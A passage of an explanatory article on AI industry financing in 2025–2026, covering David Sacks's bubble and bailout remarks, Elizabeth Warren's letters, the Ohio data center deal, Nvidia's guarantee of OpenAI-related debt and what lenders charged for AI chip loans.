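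It is hard to tell how much Friar's remark contributed to the fall in share prices. Oracle and AMD, which had large deals with OpenAI, each fell 9%. But Meta and Palantir also fell, and neither depended on OpenAI paying its bills. Her remark probably added somewhat to existing doubts about AI spending.

### Can AI be both a bubble and dangerously powerful?

Sacks argued that the public was hearing two contradictory stories about AI, and he believed neither. One was that AI was a bubble. The other was that it was close to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, and would replace everyone's jobs.

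He took "bubble" to mean that AI was "totally fake", and he was right that there is no bubble in that sense. But the word more commonly means that investment and share prices exceed what future earnings can repay, which can easily happen with a powerful technology. Suppose an AI data center costs $100 million over its life and provides services worth $150 million to its users. If competition forces the owners to sell those services for $80 million, the users are $70 million better off and the owners lose $20 million.

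Timing can have the same effect. If the loans fall due in five years and the big revenue arrives in ten, the borrowers may default even if the technology works. Many investors in internet companies lost nearly everything after 2000, even though the internet later changed most industries. In his argument about replacement, Sacks also assumes that AI can keep advancing while an AI company goes bankrupt.

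The claim that investors will lose their money because AI can't do much contradicts the claim that superintelligence is near. Sacks said that the same people were spreading both, but he didn't name any of them.

He blamed the fear of AI on three billionaires "on the left": the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, Jaan Tallinn of Skype, and Vitalik Buterin, who created the cryptocurrency Ethereum. He said they had given more than $1 billion to "Doomer think tanks" and that the money had produced hundreds of "astroturfed" organizations, meaning ones made to look like grassroots movements.

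Sacks took this from the writer Nirit Weiss-Blatt. Roytburg (2025), in *You don’t hate AI because of genuine dislike*, reported that her total was over $1 billion, but that her list of donors included Sam Bankman-Fried, the convicted founder of the crypto exchange FTX. The total covers efforts to study or reduce existential risk from AI, a much broader category than publicity. Moskovitz's foundation, Open Philanthropy, was by far the largest donor, and Roytburg noted that it also paid for technical safety research.

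Not all the money went straight into campaigns. Buterin's large gift to the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, came without conditions and partly serves as an endowment, according to the institute's *Finances* page. The page also lists Elon Musk, who is not a left-wing donor, as the funder of the institute's first research grants.

A few donors have paid for much of the work on existential risk, but that doesn't show that they caused the public's distrust of AI. Sacks's evidence, in a post that week, was a poll in which 83% of people in China thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms, compared with 39% in the United States. The two countries differ in too many ways for the gap to show what effect the donations had.

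Open Philanthropy told Roytburg that it saw enormous potential in AI along with "some unprecedented risks", and that leaders across the political spectrum shared this view. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, the movement many of these donors belong to, said that most people worried about cheating, bias and losing their jobs, which were not the billionaires' concerns. Just before Sacks spoke on the podcast, Gerstner had similarly said he thought AI was becoming unpopular because people blamed it for layoffs and higher electricity bills. He considered both beliefs false and blamed "doomers" for the fear about jobs, but neither worry depends on superintelligence.

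The funding claim also can't explain the talk of a bubble. A group that wants people to fear very powerful AI gains little by convincing them that AI is overhyped. Investors also had their own reasons for doubt that week.

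## Public and private support for AI financing after the episode

On 18 November 2025, Senator Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, wrote to Sacks and Kratsios to clarify what Sacks had promised. In the letter, which is on the committee's website, she asked five questions and set a deadline of 1 December. She asked what assistance they planned to give AI companies, and whether companies like OpenAI should receive the Chips Act tax credit or support under the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law that lets the president direct and finance industry for national defense. She also asked for the dates and participants of any meetings with AI companies about a backstop, and whether officials had prepared plans for an "explicit or implicit" one.

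The word "implicit" matters because Sacks could keep his promise to the letter while lenders went on assuming that the government would step in.

Warren also wrote that OpenAI might be pursuing "a deliberate strategy to entangle itself" with the government and the economy, so that officials would have to rescue it. OpenAI was entangled with other large companies. Dow Jones' *Is AI Too Big to Fail?* (2025) pointed out that Microsoft owned part of OpenAI, OpenAI had a stake in AMD, and Amazon had gained nearly $105 billion in market value after announcing its computing contract with OpenAI. But a company that needed more computing than it could afford would make the same deals without hoping for a rescue, and Warren had no direct evidence of intent. She also described Lehane's letter as seeking guarantees that could prop up data centers, although he had requested them for manufacturers.

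She called loan guarantees and tax credits important tools, but objected that taxpayers might carry the risk while executives and investors kept the gains. Wheeler (2025), in *OpenAI Floats Federal Support for AI Infrastructure*, a Brookings Institution commentary published the same day, asked in the subtitle what the public should expect.

Warren's letter also cited "You May Already Be Bailing Out the AI Business", a Wall Street Journal op-ed by Sarah Myers West and Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute. Public subsidies did exist, though they weren't strictly a bailout. The Dow Jones column cited the 2025 tax law, which lets companies deduct the full cost of new assets immediately. At a 21% tax rate, a company that buys $10 billion of equipment saves $2.1 billion in the first year. Compared with equal deductions over five years, getting the money early is worth about $260 million at 7% interest.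 Any profitable business can use the rule, but a company with large losses, such as OpenAI, gains little from it directly.

The White House never answered, according to *Warren Presses OpenAI CEO on Spending Commitments and Bailout Requests* (Senator Elizabeth Warren's office, 2026). Warren then wrote to Altman on 28 January, noting that he had turned down guarantees for OpenAI's data centers but had not rejected guarantees for the AI industry as a whole, which would also benefit OpenAI (Senator Elizabeth Warren's office, 2026). This was a fair reading, especially given OpenAI's policy paper of September 2025.

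Warren also calculated a gap of up to $300 billion between OpenAI's commitments and its revenue. She took the company's revenue forecasts of $100 billion in 2028 and $200 billion by 2030, generously assumed $200 billion a year from 2029 to 2033, and compared the total of $1.1 trillion with the $1.4 trillion of commitments. Her calculation leaves out the $90 billion that OpenAI expected for 2026 and 2027 together, but it also assumes that all revenue is available for computing deals. If the $90 billion is included and other running costs take 40% of revenue, as in the earlier check of Gerstner's arithmetic, the gap is nearly $690 billion. Revenue growth after 2030 could close some of it.

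### Sacks on growth and recession

Six days after Warren's first letter, Sacks cited a Wall Street Journal report that AI investment accounted for nearly half of economic growth in the first half of 2025, and wrote that a reversal would risk a recession. "We can't afford to go backwards," he added, as quoted in Jain's *David Sacks Clarifies He Remains Opposed To AI Bailouts*. Many readers took this as an early argument for a bailout. The next day he said he was "puzzled" that anyone could think so, since he had already opposed a bailout and didn't believe one was needed.

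The two positions are consistent, since an official can think that a slump would be terrible and still think that rescuing companies would be worse. But the post gave lenders less reason to believe the promise. On the podcast, he had argued that the country could let a company fail because its rivals would take over. That argument doesn't apply to a reversal across the whole industry, which he now said the country had to avoid.

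He went further in May 2026, writing that AI had supplied 75% of first-quarter growth and that stopping its progress "would be equivalent to halting the U.S. economy". According to *Trump's former AI czar says the quiet part out loud* (Bove, 2026), the 75% figure probably came from investment in computers, software, and research and development, which accounted for 1.52 percentage points of the 2% growth, or 76%.

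That figure overstates AI's contribution because it includes all business software and research, whether or not they involve AI. Consumer spending added 1.08 points, or 54% of growth by the same method, so the two shares total 130%. They can exceed 100% because other parts of GDP shrank or are subtracted when it is calculated. Imports are subtracted, for example, and American data centers rely heavily on imported chips.

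Josh Bivens, an economist at the Economic Policy Institute, made much lower estimates. His undated slides, *Too many thoughts on AI driven spending*, attributed only about 0.4 points of growth to AI capital spending. In his *AI briefing*, also undated, he estimated the effect of a $10 trillion fall in share prices. People cut their spending by about two cents for each dollar of stock wealth they lose, so consumption would drop by $200 billion, or 0.65% of GDP. He thought this probably wouldn't push a healthy economy into recession on its own. Adding the lost investment brought his estimate to about 1% of GDP, which he called "halfway to recession". So Sacks was right to worry about a reversal, but by Bivens's estimates, an AI downturn would have to coincide with another decline to cause the recession Sacks described.

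Sacks had left his White House post by then, less than five months after promising that there would be no bailout, a promise that was never made law. Reuters reported on 26 March 2026 that his time as a special government employee had ended and that he would co-chair the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, which can make recommendations but doesn't run programs. That September, CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* still called him a top Trump adviser on AI. In October, Trump gave the job of AI czar to Jay Clayton, his director of national intelligence (Duster, *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar*, 2026).

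### Government help for a data center in Ohio

The largest test of these promises was in Pike County, Ohio. SB Energy, a developer owned by SoftBank, planned a campus for OpenAI at and around a former uranium-enrichment plant, partly on federal land. The Straits Times' *Nvidia in talks with OpenAI to guarantee $322b financing for data centre* (2026) reports that the US government controls the site's power, which Japan is funding under a trade deal with a $33 billion pledge for a natural gas plant. (The headline is in Singapore dollars.) Gerstner had suggested something similar for nuclear plants on the podcast.

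Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick helped decide who got access to the power. Anthropic, Microsoft and Google had also spoken to him about the project. This arrangement gives the government influence over which AI company can expand, without putting a loan guarantee on its books. It is also hard to reconcile with Altman's view that governments shouldn't pick winners.

Pike County (2026) also published proposed terms on 18 November under which SB Energy would pay no property tax on each data center building for 15 years. In exchange, the company would pay $1.5 billion if it built all 17 buildings, including $120 million due whether or not any of them was operating. A separate $300 million depends on a sales-tax exemption for construction materials.

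Federal regulators also changed how they interpret existing rules on data-center debt. In July 2026, staff at the Securities and Exchange Commission concluded that some of this debt falls outside the rules that make sponsors of securitized loans keep part of the risk. Hong (2026), in *OpenAI data center deal with Nvidia comes in $145 billion lower*, reported that this would make it easier to raise outside money. The change costs taxpayers nothing up front, but its drawback is similar to that of a full guarantee, since whoever arranges a loan has less reason to check it if others will bear all the losses.

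None of this is a federal guarantee of OpenAI's debt or rent. In its announcement of the Ohio deal, NVIDIA (2026) named the Energy and Commerce Departments as collaborators on the campus, but the only credit support it described was its own.

### Nvidia as the guarantor

OpenAI needed a guarantor because it lacked an investment-grade credit rating, as Constantin explained in *Nvidia in talks to guarantee $250bn of OpenAI data centre debt* (2026). With a guarantee from Nvidia, lenders could rely on the chipmaker's credit instead. Friar had wanted the government to provide such a guarantee eight months earlier.

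The Wall Street Journal reported on 26 July that Nvidia was discussing guarantees of about $250 billion for the lease and debt of a 10-gigawatt campus. The guarantees would not cover the chips, and Nvidia was separately considering financing up to $350 billion of chip purchases. Nvidia's shares fell about 4.5% during the day after the report. By 14 August the planned guarantee was below $120 billion, and on 17 August Nvidia signed a guarantee capped at $105 billion.

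Hong took the reduction as a sign of concern about AI companies financing one another. Patrizio (2026), in *Nvidia scales back financing guarantee for OpenAI data center*, suggested that it might reflect a lack of confidence in OpenAI. However, the smaller guarantee covers only about half of the site. The full site is planned at 10 gigawatts, with 8 for computing equipment and the rest for cooling and other overheads, and the signed deal covers 4.25 of those 8. If Nvidia had scaled down the original $250 billion guarantee in proportion, it would have come to about $133 billion. So roughly four-fifths of the cut came from covering less of the campus, and Nvidia has an option to add the rest of the campus later.

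Even the reduced guarantee is more than six times the total that the Energy Department had guaranteed by the end of 2011 under the program that backed Solyndra.

### Who pays if OpenAI cannot

According to Dina's *Nvidia's $105bn Ohio guarantee covers buildings, not OpenAI* (2026), Nvidia pays only if OpenAI defaults on a lease or becomes insolvent. SB Energy must first look for another tenant at the same price. If it can't find one, it must try to sell the site. Nvidia then covers the remaining shortfall up to the cap, and OpenAI must repay Nvidia.

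If the guaranteed value of the buildings were $50 billion and SB Energy could sell them for only $30 billion, Nvidia would pay the $20 billion difference and become a creditor of OpenAI for that amount. If OpenAI were insolvent, Nvidia might recover very little of it.

| Party | What it has at stake | Position after an OpenAI default |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | A 20-year lease and a stake in SB Energy | Owes rent, and owes Nvidia for anything it pays out |
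| SB Energy and its lenders | The cost of the campus | Must relet or sell, and bear any loss that the guarantee doesn't cover |
| Nvidia | Up to $105 billion, plus $1.5 billion invested in SB Energy | Pays the covered shortfall and may lose chip sales |

NVIDIA's *Securing the Infrastructure of Intelligence* describes support for "defined portions of lease and power payments" as well as for the value of the site, so the guarantee is not as separate from OpenAI's rent as Dina's title suggests. The company also says that its exposure shrinks as OpenAI pays rent, and that the guarantee takes effect in phases as data centers enter service between 2028 and 2030. If OpenAI failed in 2027, the guarantee would therefore probably do little for construction lenders.

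Taxpayers owe nothing under this contract. Nvidia's shareholders bear the risk, and unlike taxpayers they can sell their shares if they dislike it.

### Why critics call it circular

Michael Burry, an investor who was betting against Nvidia's shares, summed up the July proposal as "around and around we go". Nvidia is helping to finance a campus that will use only its chips, so some of the demand for its chips depends on its own credit. Its reported sales then partly reflect its willingness to take a risk on the customer, even though they look like evidence that customers want AI computing.

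Nvidia argues that the deal isn't circular because OpenAI will pay the lease. That is true if all goes well, but the guarantee is there in case OpenAI doesn't pay. Nvidia's better argument is that other AI companies and cloud providers could rent the site instead. Like Sacks's argument about replacement, this works if OpenAI fails alone. In an industry-wide slump, SB Energy would struggle to find a tenant at the same price, and Nvidia would have to pay just as its chip sales were falling. A government is a stronger guarantor in this respect because its income doesn't depend on demand for chips.

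The deal may still be sensible for Nvidia. Nvidia expects each generation of its systems at the site to bring in $150 billion to $200 billion of revenue, and even a 10% chance of having to pay the full $105 billion would mean an expected loss of only $10.5 billion. However, circular financing makes a slump worse for the supplier than lost sales alone would.

In early December 2026, Pike County was still seeking public comments before a final agreement with SB Energy. The government's funding agreement for the power plants was also unsigned, according to *What Closed, and What Is Still Waiting* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026). OpenAI expects the project's first 800 megawatts in 2028, largely using existing power infrastructure. The rest needs new power plants and transmission lines.

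### What lenders charged without a federal guarantee

Other companies did borrow against AI chips, and their loans show how much a creditworthy backer can lower the interest rate. CoreWeave paid an effective 7% on a loan secured on equipment that serves Meta, for which lenders relied on Meta's contract. It paid 9% to 11% on more recent loans that it guaranteed itself, and 15% on one from 2023, Cape Fear Advisors found. On $10 billion of debt, a difference of two to four percentage points is $200 million to $400 million a year in interest. The loans differ in other ways too, but this is close to the $337 million in the illustrative example of a government guarantee.

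Friar had explained that uncertainty about the useful life of chips made the debt expensive. Lenders have partly dealt with this by asking for faster repayment. In December, SpaceX agreed to lease up to $51.3 billion of chips from a company managed by the investment firm Apollo. SpaceX pays 15% of the price at the start and the rest over 4.75 years, at a rate of about 8.28%. After three years, it owes about 31% of the price, which is less than the chips would be worth if they kept 40% of their value, as in the earlier example. The borrower in that example still owed 70%.

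These terms protect the lender without public money, but they require a borrower that can make large payments early. Unlike SpaceX, OpenAI doesn't have an investment-grade rating, so a guarantee would be worth more to OpenAI than to SpaceX and would cost the guarantor more in expected losses.

### The episode's forecasts and the figures for 2026

Friar said in January 2026 that OpenAI's annualized revenue had passed $20 billion in 2025, as Altman had forecast. Warren's letter to Altman cited internal company forecasts of $30 billion in revenue in 2026, then $60 billion in revenue and a $40 billion loss in 2027. Revenue would then have to grow 67% to reach the $100 billion that Gerstner used for 2028. This is slower than the doubling forecast for 2027, but the company would have to add $40 billion in sales in one year.

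Gerstner was also right that some commitments were flexible. Nvidia's planned investment of up to $100 billion in OpenAI was still unsigned in December 2025, according to Fortune's *Nvidia CFO admits the $100 billion OpenAI megadeal 'still' isn't* (2025). Still, by August 2026, Nvidia put OpenAI's existing and planned commitments at about 12 gigawatts of Nvidia systems through 2030, up from 10 gigawatts in the letter of intent.

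Estimated costs have risen since Gerstner made his calculation. Nvidia estimated in August that each gigawatt would require $50 billion to $60 billion in total spending, compared with the $47 billion implied by Altman's figures. At that price, 30 gigawatts would cost $1.5 trillion to $1.8 trillion. Gerstner's assumption that partners would bear half of the cost looks no stronger. In Ohio, SB Energy will pay for the buildings first, but OpenAI has agreed to pay rent on them for up to 20 years.

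Gerstner had also expected construction to slow if revenue flattened across the industry. Spending plans showed no sign of slowing by July 2026, when The Straits Times reported that technology giants were set to spend more than $700 billion that year. They were increasingly borrowing and selling shares to pay for AI infrastructure. Companies that depend on outside money may have to stop building if investors lose confidence, even if customers still want more computing.
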